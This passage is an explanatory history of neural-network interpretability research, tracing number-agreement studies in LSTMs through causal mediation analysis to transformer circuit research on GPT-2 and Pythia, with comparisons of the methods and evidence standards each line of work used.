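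Before 2019, researchers had also found cells with a readable function in larger recurrent networks. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016) plotted cells that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict text and found a sentiment unit that separated positive from negative reviews. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) studied a network that reads one character at a time and found a cell that tracked the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Linzen and colleagues (2016) had plotted units for number and for embedded clauses.

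Lakretz and colleagues cite all four of these studies and claim to add a systematic, cell-level account of how a network processes a linguistic phenomenon. Their account does go further than describing a sentiment unit, which only requires showing what the unit responds to. To explain agreement, they also had to work out how the subject's number enters a unit, why the next noun does not overwrite it, and how it reaches the verb. Their evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others, but none of the earlier studies they cite had attempted all of them.

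### The words "circuit" and "mechanistic"

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues wanted a "mechanistic understanding" of agreement, and they called units 776, 988 and 1150 the central part of a "neural" circuit. They took this approach from neuroscience, where a circuit is a group of connected cells that perform a function together.

Later researchers made the definition of a circuit stricter. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes circuits as sub-networks of components that closely reproduce the full model's performance on a narrow task. Showing that the three LSTM units meet this definition would require keeping them intact, fixing the other 1,297 at their averages, and checking that the model still gets number agreement right. Lakretz and colleagues did not run this test, but they claimed only that the units were the central part of a circuit, and the central part need not work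 alone.

"Mechanistic" is harder to pin down. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word, and the 2019 study fits three of them at least in part:

| What people call mechanistic | Does the 2019 LSTM study fit? |
|---|---|
| Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Yes for the two number units, less clearly for unit 1150 |
| Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
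| Research from the community that calls itself mechanistic | No |
| Any research on interpreting AI models | Yes |

Some researchers want a still narrower definition, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. The LSTM account does not meet it, because much of what controls the gates remains unexplained. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this definition would also exclude most early work in the mechanistic community. It would exclude the final Pythia circuit as well, which omits the first MLP, where the number signal may originate.

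Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020, a year after Lakretz and colleagues released their paper. Olah wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's answer. The term marked an important new direction for researchers who studied image models, but a much smaller change for those who studied language models, because they were already examining and altering individual components.

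### The line through language research

Giulianelli and colleagues presented their correction of the LSTM's activations in 2018 at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, for language researchers who study the inside of neural networks. The survey by Mueller and colleagues lists it among the "first hints" of current causal research on neural networks. According to the survey, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) then made this kind of research widely popular. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the survey and the 2020 paper, so he was partly judging his own work.

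Vig and colleagues adapted causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to language models. Suppose that a drug causes headaches, that patients take aspirin for them, and that the aspirin also affects the disease. The method separates the drug's effect through the aspirin, the mediator, from its direct effect. In a language model, a changed word corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin. The method works better on models than on patients because an experimenter can run the same sentence with and without the change, but cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

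Vig and colleagues used gender bias as their test case. After "The nurse said that", one version of GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is therefore 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The researchers measured each neuron's indirect effect by activation patching, which others later applied to agreement.

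In GPT-2 Small, the indirect effects of all the neurons, measured one at a time, added up to only 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. However, much of the gap could come from measuring effects as ratios, even if each neuron acts independently. If each of 100 neurons independently multiplies the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply it by about 131, for an effect of about 130.

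The LSTM work was a precedent for Vig and colleagues but not the source of their method, which they credit to the statistical literature, especially Judea Pearl's work from 2001. They describe the 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues as one of the few earlier causal studies of language models. Inspired by its results, they suggest that mediation analysis could help to decide where to alter a model to reduce its bias. The longer version of their paper does not cite the 2019 study by Lakretz and colleagues.

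The 2021 transformer study by Finlayson and colleagues draws much more clearly on the LSTM studies. They combined the method of Vig and colleagues with the sentence templates of Lakretz and colleagues, and they cite both LSTM studies as earlier causal work on agreement. Their co-author Tal Linzen had also co-written the 2016 agreement study and the paper that introduced the Gulordava network, and their other co-authors Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Stuart Shieber had worked with Vig. This is the best evidence that the LSTM studies influenced later research, though it shows more influence on the research question and test sentences than on the method.

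Histories of the field place the 2019 study in different categories. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues first list it among studies that use probing classifiers, and they criticize researchers for often failing to check such results causally. Elsewhere they cite it as evidence that sets of neurons can carry out basic linguistic functions. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it as an analysis of individual neurons. This last category fits better, because Lakretz and colleagues found their main result by ablation and used classifiers mostly to study the other units.

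### The line through image models

The second line of research starts with the Circuits thread. In its first article, Olah and colleagues set out to use the weights connecting neurons in image models to explain what the neurons do. Lakretz and colleagues had already done something very similar when they used the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units to infer its influence on those units, but the published histories describe no link between the two projects.

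Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They compared it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer reconstructs readable source code from a finished program. Olsson and colleagues (2022) described induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to what followed it, so the model predicts "B". Earlier researchers had mostly described attention heads one at a time, but this explanation depended on how pairs of heads work together.

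Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 Small for finishing sentences such as "When Ann and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". Two of the standards that circuit researchers now use, faithfulness and completeness, come from this work. A circuit is complete if disabling it does as much damage as disabling all the components under study.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose the full model favours "Ann" by 4.0 and the circuit alone favours it by 3.8, so the circuit is faithful. If the model still favours "Ann" by 2.5 after the experimenter disables the circuit, other components must be able to do the same job, so the circuit is incomplete. The backup heads that researchers found for this task create this problem.

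Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the circuit research community moved into language research without engaging with the people already working there. Many members came from other fields, often because they believed that understanding language models could make them less dangerous. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, which many language researchers did not read. Their popular guides often began the field's history in 2021 or 2022, after the main LSTM studies.

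This makes it unlikely that the LSTM studies had a strong direct influence, but it does not show what Olah, Elhage or Wang had read. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list some of their own earlier papers among the older community's work, so they describe the split from that side. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, reports the newer community's reply that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

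The two lines of research were never fully separate. Mechanistic researchers used activation patching, a technique from the first line, without always knowing where it came from. Vig's group and another led by Geiger had used it on neural networks in 2020. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, traced it instead to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, an attribution that Saphra and Wiegreffe correct.

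By 2024, the two lines of research also had people in common. Samuel Marks and Can Rager, who built the circuits of features for agreement in Pythia, helped write the survey with Mueller and Belinkov. The 2026 study of Pythia combines both lines. Its task goes back to Linzen and colleagues, while its mean ablation and its method for tracing routes through attention heads follow Wang and colleagues.

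Some of the 2026 study's similarities to the LSTM work are not signs of influence. Lakretz and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by proposing to study when the number units appear during training. In 2026, Yao and colleagues followed an agreement circuit through training, but they present this as continuing recent work on models whose developers had released intermediate versions. Without the LSTM papers, the methods of circuit research would probably be much the same, although fewer researchers might have tried them on agreement.

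### Methods and standards of evidence

The table compares two of the LSTM studies with the Pythia study.

| | Lakretz and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts | Disable each of 1,300 units; predict depth from all units | Compute gradients along paths from subject to verb | Rank neurons by gradients; intervene on each attention head |
| Testing causes | Set units to zero | Fix values at chosen words to their averages | Set parts to their averages; patch them from a contrasting sentence |
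| Establishing connections | Read the weights between units | Multiply rates of change along a path | Patch a neuron with a route open, then blocked |
| Measuring how much the parts explain | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with and without a path | Necessity and sufficiency |
| Predicting new behaviour | Yes, in the Italian study | No tested prediction | No reported prediction |

Later circuit research improves most on the LSTM studies in how it establishes connections. The weights from unit 1150 show only that the unit could influence the gates. Blocking a route, as Yao and colleagues did, shows whether the connection affects the model's choice of verb.

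Later circuit researchers also measure how much of a behaviour is explained by the components they identify. The LSTM ablations provide only part of this evidence, because they show that the number units are necessary but not that they are sufficient.

In 2020, Lu and colleagues came closer to later circuit research with an experiment that closely resembles a later test of faithfulness. They kept only the subject's path, and accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 87% for the whole network. If guessing scores 50%, the path preserved 20 of the network's 37 points above chance, or 54%. This result is modest, especially since the path runs through all the units in both layers, not just the two number units.

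The older search was more direct in one respect, because Lakretz and colleagues disabled every unit, one at a time. Pythia-1b has about a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the LSTM has units, and testing each one separately at many stages of training would take far too long. Yao and colleagues intervened on the neurons their gradients picked out, so they might never have tested a neuron that the gradients wrongly ranked low.

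The LSTM researchers also used their account to predict a previously unreported error in the network, on the inner verb of a nested clause. This is a more demanding test than necessity and sufficiency, which describe how well a circuit accounts for behaviour that the experimenters already know about. Lakretz and colleagues also made predictions because they hoped to learn about people as well as networks. In 2019 they conjectured that the human brain, too, has separate short-range and long-range units for number, and that cells tracking sentence structure interact with the long-range ones.

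Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on several new kinds of sentence, which shows how widely it applies, but they did not use it to predict where the model would make mistakes. Nested clauses would be a good way to test such predictions. Before the inner verb in "the guards that the doctor near the cars likes", the head L13 H7 has to copy the number of "doctor", not "guards". If the model predicts "like", an experimenter could check whether the head copied the plural from "guards" and whether patching in the singular corrects the verb.
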